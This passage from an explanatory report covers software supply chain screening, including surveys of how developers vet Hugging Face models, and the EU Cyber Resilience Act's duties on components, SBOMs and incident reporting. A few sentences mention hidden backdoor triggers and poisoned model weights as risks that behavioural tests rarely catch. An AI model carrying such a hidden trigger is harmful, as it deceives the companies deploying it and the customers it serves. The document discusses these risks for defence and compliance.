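Interviews can explain why people take a risk seriously, but they usually reach specialists. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) asked eleven practitioners, from companies including Google, Oracle and Sonatype, to rate warning signs in dependencies. The practitioners were recruited from a mailing list about the researchers' own supply-chain work, so they probably know and care more about the subject than most developers do.

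### Before adopting a model

Black Duck reports that 49% of organisations include open-source AI models in the software they ship. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) asked 1,838 people who had used Hugging Face models in their own applications how they choose and check those models, and 95 (about 5%) answered.

When asked for their three biggest worries, 42.1% of the users included performance that falls short of the developer's claims, and 18.9% included security flaws in the weights or code. To verify which base model a model came from, 40% used the labels and descriptions on the hub, which the uploader writes. Only 14.7% inspected the weights or audited the model by hand.

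That 14.7% is 14 of 95 respondents, so even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because people who care about where models come from were probably more likely to answer, and the share among all users may well be smaller. The survey also reached individual developers, some of whom may work at companies where a security team does the checking.

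Many users test a model's behaviour, especially when its documentation is incomplete. One described running small experiments to measure how much memory the model needed and how fast it ran. Tests like these can show whether a model is good enough for the job, but they would reveal a hidden trigger only by chance.

Developers' practice in public code looks worse than what they report. Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, and found 3,757 of them in use across 5,040 repositories. Some developers had loaded a flagged model with `trust_remote_code` switched on, which allows code from the model's repository to run.

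These 5,040 cases may not all be security failures. The most frequently used flagged model was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests, and other scanners' flags on model files have mostly turned out to be false alarms. A program that loads a model also contains no trace of checks done elsewhere, such as a company's scan of every model on an internal mirror. Private company code may have more or fewer such cases than public code.

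Developers can also trust weak protections. Digregorio and colleagues showed 62 practitioners pairs of nearly identical code for loading a model, one with a safety setting on and one with it off. The setting clearly changed how secure the practitioners thought the code was. One of the settings was Keras's safe mode, which doesn't stop every attack. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so this sample wasn't random either.

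Companies' official claims are much more favourable, with 97% of enterprises in JFrog's report claiming to have certified AI governance. A company can follow a strict policy and never download any of the 495 malicious models that JFrog found on public hubs, so the two figures don't conflict, although daily.dev calls them a stark contradiction. But the 97% is hard to reconcile with the 14 in 95 who inspect a model themselves, unless most companies use "governance" to mean that somebody approved the model's name and licence.

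### Which checks companies are known to use

| Threat | Available check | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerability in a package | SBOM and composition analysis | Tools are widely available, but Black Duck found years-old jQuery flaws in about a quarter of codebases |
| Copied or undeclared code | Matching code fragments and compiled files | Auditors do it for acquisitions; none of the five generators that Reichmann and colleagues tested found a copied file |
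| Malicious new release | Waiting period or malware detector, ideally on an internal mirror | Single cases such as OpenAI; Sonatype sees many builds that bypass mirrors |
| Package that doesn't match its source | Provenance attestation, independent rebuild | Debian rebuilds its packages; little evidence from companies |
| Harmful code in a model file | Safe formats, file scan, restricted loading | DoorDash says it allows only secure formats; Nguyen and colleagues found flagged models in 5,040 public repositories |
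| Model with a false or unknown origin | Signed records, comparison of weights | 14 of the 95 users surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues inspect weights or audit by hand |
| Hidden behaviour in the weights | Behavioural tests, backdoor scanner | Users test for quality; almost no public evidence that companies look for triggers |

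## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and the duty to check components

Companies have mostly been free to decide how carefully they check the components they use. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847; European Parliament and Council, 2024) is changing this in the European Union. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network, such as baby monitors and phone apps. A company that sells such a product under its own name counts as its manufacturer and is responsible for the security of the whole product, including any free components written by people outside the company.

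The law entered into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

### What a company owes for code it didn't write

Article 13 requires companies to exercise "due diligence" so that the third-party components they build into a product don't compromise its security. This duty explicitly covers open-source components that nobody sells. Annex I, which lists the technical requirements, also requires the company to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the top-level dependencies. The national authorities that enforce the law can ask for the SBOM, but the company doesn't have to publish it.

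The same annex, reprinted at cyberresilienceact.eu, allows a product onto the market only if it has no known exploitable vulnerabilities. The law calls a vulnerability exploitable only if an attacker could effectively use it under practical conditions. Most of the codebases in Black Duck's audit contained known vulnerabilities, but they would not necessarily fail this requirement, because many known flaws are in functions that a product never calls. A company that ships one of the years-old jQuery flaws would need to argue that attackers could not effectively use it in its product.

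After release, the company must deal with vulnerabilities in the product and all its components for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If the maintainer of an open-source component does not help, the company has to find another solution, such as disabling the affected function, replacing the component or writing a patch itself, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). This could be expensive, because products often contain abandoned components.

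A company that finds a flaw in a component must also report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Maintainers should welcome the fixes, but duplicate reports could burden them. If 500 companies scanned the same package with the same tool, its maintainer could receive 500 reports of the same flaw, and curl's team already struggles with far fewer reports. The Commission's final guidance of July 2026 mostly prevents this. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company needn't report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it, or if the component no longer has a maintainer.

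### Reporting to the authorities

Since September, a manufacturer has had to notify the authorities when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
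| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the website that receives the reports and passes them to national incident response teams. The company must also inform affected users. The reporting period starts once an initial assessment has given the company reasonable certainty, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains.

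Under the guidance, a company has to report a flaw in a third-party component only if someone has exploited it in the company's own product. The company still has to fix the flaw if its product is vulnerable.

Some attacks on developers' machines could also be reportable, because the law counts an incident as severe if it could lead to malicious code running in a product or on a user's system. The credential theft that put OpenAI's signing certificates at risk in May might therefore count if it happened today.

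### Fines and older products

Breaking the main rules can cost a company up to €15 million or, if its worldwide annual turnover is above €600 million, up to 2.5% of that turnover. A separate EU product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for certain kinds of damage from a defective product without proving negligence. A lack of security updates can make a product defective.

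According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, the reporting duty already covers products placed on the market before 11 December 2027, but the main duties apply to them only if someone substantially modifies them later. This exception could be large for software, because under the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a minor update keeps the release date of the original version. An app released in November 2027 could stay outside the component rules for years if its later updates only fixed bugs. An update that let the app's AI model issue refunds would probably be a substantial modification, because it would add a new risk.

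The deadlines have not changed so far. The July guidance is not binding and changed no dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), which still listed the same dates in September.

### Unpaid maintainers and stewards

The Commission's first draft, from September 2022, exempted open-source software only if people developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. It didn't make clear what counted as commercial activity, which could include charging for technical support. In April 2023, the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organisations warned in an open letter that the draft would discourage open-source development. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, feared it could be liable for products containing Python code, even though it earned nothing from them.

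The final text addresses most of these objections. The manufacturer's duties apply to open-source software only if its maker earns money from it, for example by charging for it or using it to sell other services. Financial support from companies doesn't by itself make a project commercial, and neither do donations accepted without seeking a profit. People who contribute code to a project they don't control have no duties. A registry such as PyPI doesn't become a seller just by hosting packages.

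The law also created the open-source steward, a category between manufacturer and volunteer. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Authorities can't fine stewards, but a steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with them. From 11 December 2027 it must also report exploited vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), though only to the extent that it takes part in the development.

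Only organisations can be stewards, so an unpaid individual like Lasse Collin, who maintains XZ, has no duties under the law. If a company sells one version of its software and gives away a nearly identical one, it is the manufacturer of the paid version and has a steward's duties for the free one, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

Critics also objected to the reporting deadlines. In October 2023, dozens of security experts warned that a government collection of unpatched vulnerabilities would attract spies and criminals. The Act kept the 24-hour deadline, but the early warning can be short, and a national team can delay passing on a report for security reasons. This only partly addresses the experts' concern, since the fuller notification is due within 72 hours, when many flaws will still have no patch.

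Making the seller responsible seems right, because the seller knows how the product uses each library, makes money from the product and can choose a different library. The author of a compression library can't know whether it will end up in a login server or a baby monitor, and earns nothing from either. If Collin had faced fines under the law, he would probably have quit as maintainer.

The drawback is that a thousand companies may each take a quick look at the same package without any of them examining it closely. The law allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for open-source projects, and companies that use a project could pay for its attestation. One thorough assessment could then serve all of them.

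### An app with 300 packages and a downloaded model

The Act would not cover the original version of the customer-service app from the first section, because customers use it through a web page. Under the guidance, a web application used only in a browser is not a product with digital elements, unless it supports the functions of one. Suppose the company turns the customer-service app into a phone app that customers install. The phone app contains 40 packages that the developers chose, 260 transitive dependencies, and a language model from Hugging Face that runs on the phone.

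Before selling the app, the company has to write a risk assessment and keep it with the SBOM, the test results and the reasons for its chosen support period. It must normally keep these records for at least ten years. The maker of an ordinary app can assess its own compliance, so an authority might not read the records unless something goes wrong.

| Part of the app | Must the SBOM list it? | Other duties |
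|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen packages | Yes | Due diligence, and fixing vulnerabilities |
| 260 transitive dependencies | No | The same |
| Model weights | Unclear | The risk assessment has to cover what the model could do |
| Test runner and bundler, which customers don't receive | No | Only indirect, as a risk to how the company produces the app |

The minimum SBOM would omit 260 of the 300 packages. Searching such a list would not have found the malicious dependency in the axios attack. But the company has to handle vulnerabilities in all 300 packages, which it can hardly do without listing them. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, already asks companies in a technical guideline to list the transitive dependencies they deliver with their products. Common SBOM tools would still miss some of them.

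### What counts as due diligence

The law lets a company match its effort to the risk. A package that encrypts customers' messages deserves more attention than one that formats dates. The Commission's FAQs suggest actions such as these:

- Check whether the component has the CE marking, the label with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules.
- Check whether it receives regular security updates.
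- Look it up in public vulnerability databases, or run composition analysis.
- Read its SBOM, if there is one.
- Carry out further security tests, such as feeding it malformed input or watching its network traffic.
- Isolate highly critical components from the rest of the product.

The March draft describes how to choose among them. The company works out what the product needs from the component and then verifies that the component provides it. For the encryption package, this could mean testing whether it rejects forged certificates. OSADL (2026), an industry association for open-source software, likewise concludes that a company needn't assess a component's security in general.

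Most of these actions would not have caught the attacks in the earlier sections. XZ and LiteLLM received regular updates, and no vulnerability database listed their malicious releases in time. Most open-source packages will never have a CE marking, because nobody sells them. Only the last two actions had a real chance of helping, since watching network traffic could have exposed LiteLLM's credential stealer and isolation could have limited what it reached.

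The FAQs don't mention waiting before an update, running a malware detector or comparing a package with its source code. A company may do all three, but it could instead choose the cheapest actions on the FAQs' list and still have a respectable file to show an inspector. Its legal position would remain uncertain, because Article 13 requires enough care that components don't compromise the product. An authority could reasonably argue that a company hadn't taken enough care if it shipped a component release that was ten minutes old.

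Official standards should eventually make this more definite. A company is presumed to comply with the law if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for the purpose. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had not recognised any for this law, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

### Whether weights are a component

The law defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". The March draft describes two kinds of code, machine code and source code, and both consist of instructions. A safetensors file holds only numbers, so on a literal reading it is neither software nor a software component, although the library that loads it is both. A pickle file more plausibly counts as software because it contains instructions.

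The opposite reading is also reasonable, because the weights determine what the app tells customers and the app can't work without them. It would be odd if a company had to check the date-formatting package but not the model. Neither the law's definitions nor the Commission's explanations of them settle the point. The Commission has said that later guidance may cover how the law fits with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

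The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be protected against poisoned data and poisoned models where appropriate. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own security requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the protection the AI Act requires. A customer-service app would not normally be high-risk.

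The uncertainty affects the SBOM more than the company's other duties, and the company would be wise to list the model there anyway. The risk assessment has to cover the whole product in foreseeable use, including attempts by customers to manipulate the model. The company can't rule out a hidden trigger in the weights, but it can show an authority that the model has no access to payments or to other customers' data.

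The company could also run the model on its own servers. A server program counts as part of the product if the company designed it and the app needs it for one of its functions. If the company instead pays for another company's standard model service, that service is an outside risk that the app must be able to withstand.

### The American approach

The United States tried to improve software security through government purchasing. Following an executive order of May 2021, the White House budget office ruled in 2022 that federal agencies could use a company's software only if the company attested that it followed certain secure development practices. On the standard form, released in March 2024, companies confirmed that they made a good-faith effort to maintain trusted supply chains and used automated tools to check for vulnerabilities. The attestation covered the finished product, including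 its open-source code. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM.

Companies assessed themselves, and the government could do little to check their answers. In January 2025, the Biden administration ordered a system in which companies would submit evidence for CISA to verify. The Trump administration cancelled that plan in June 2025.

In January 2026, the budget office withdrew the attestation rule in memorandum M-26-05. The office considered the process burdensome and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real security. Each agency now decides what to ask of its suppliers based on the risk. Agencies may still use the old form or require an SBOM in a contract.

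U.S. federal SBOM guidance has become more demanding. CISA's 2026 minimum elements include transitive dependencies, which the EU's legal minimum leaves out. But CISA's document is only a recommendation, while the EU's rule comes with fines. Connected medical devices are an exception in the United States, where federal law requires their makers to give the regulator an SBOM when they apply for approval. The House committees' AI bill of materials is still only a proposal.

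The American rule never applied to companies that sold only to private customers, but the European law covers anyone who sells a connected product in the EU, including American companies.

### Early signs

ENISA's reporting website opened on 11 September, the day the duty began. The first version works only in English, and companies can't connect their own software to it, so staff must fill in a web form for each event. It also doesn't record when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Companies therefore have to prove from their own records that they met the 24-hour deadline, and an authority may find it hard to show that a company missed it.

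Many companies started preparing late. In a Linux Foundation survey published in March 2025, 62% of respondents knew little or nothing about the law, and 46% of manufacturers said they relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes. The respondents came from the open-source world, so companies elsewhere may have known even less. Awareness has probably grown since then. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, which offers tools for generating SBOMs, ENISA's work with small and medium-sized companies in summer 2026 suggested that they had heard of the law but often lacked the means to comply.

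It is too early to tell whether the law will improve screening, because the duty to check components doesn't apply until December 2027. The American experience offers little guidance, since companies signed attestations for less than two years and there is hardly any public evidence on whether their software became safer. A better test would be to repeat an audit like Black Duck's in 2029 on products that companies sell in the EU. If a quarter of them still contained the old jQuery flaws, the law would have produced mostly paperwork. A drop would be good evidence of better screening for known vulnerabilities, but little evidence about malicious packages, which such audits rarely find.
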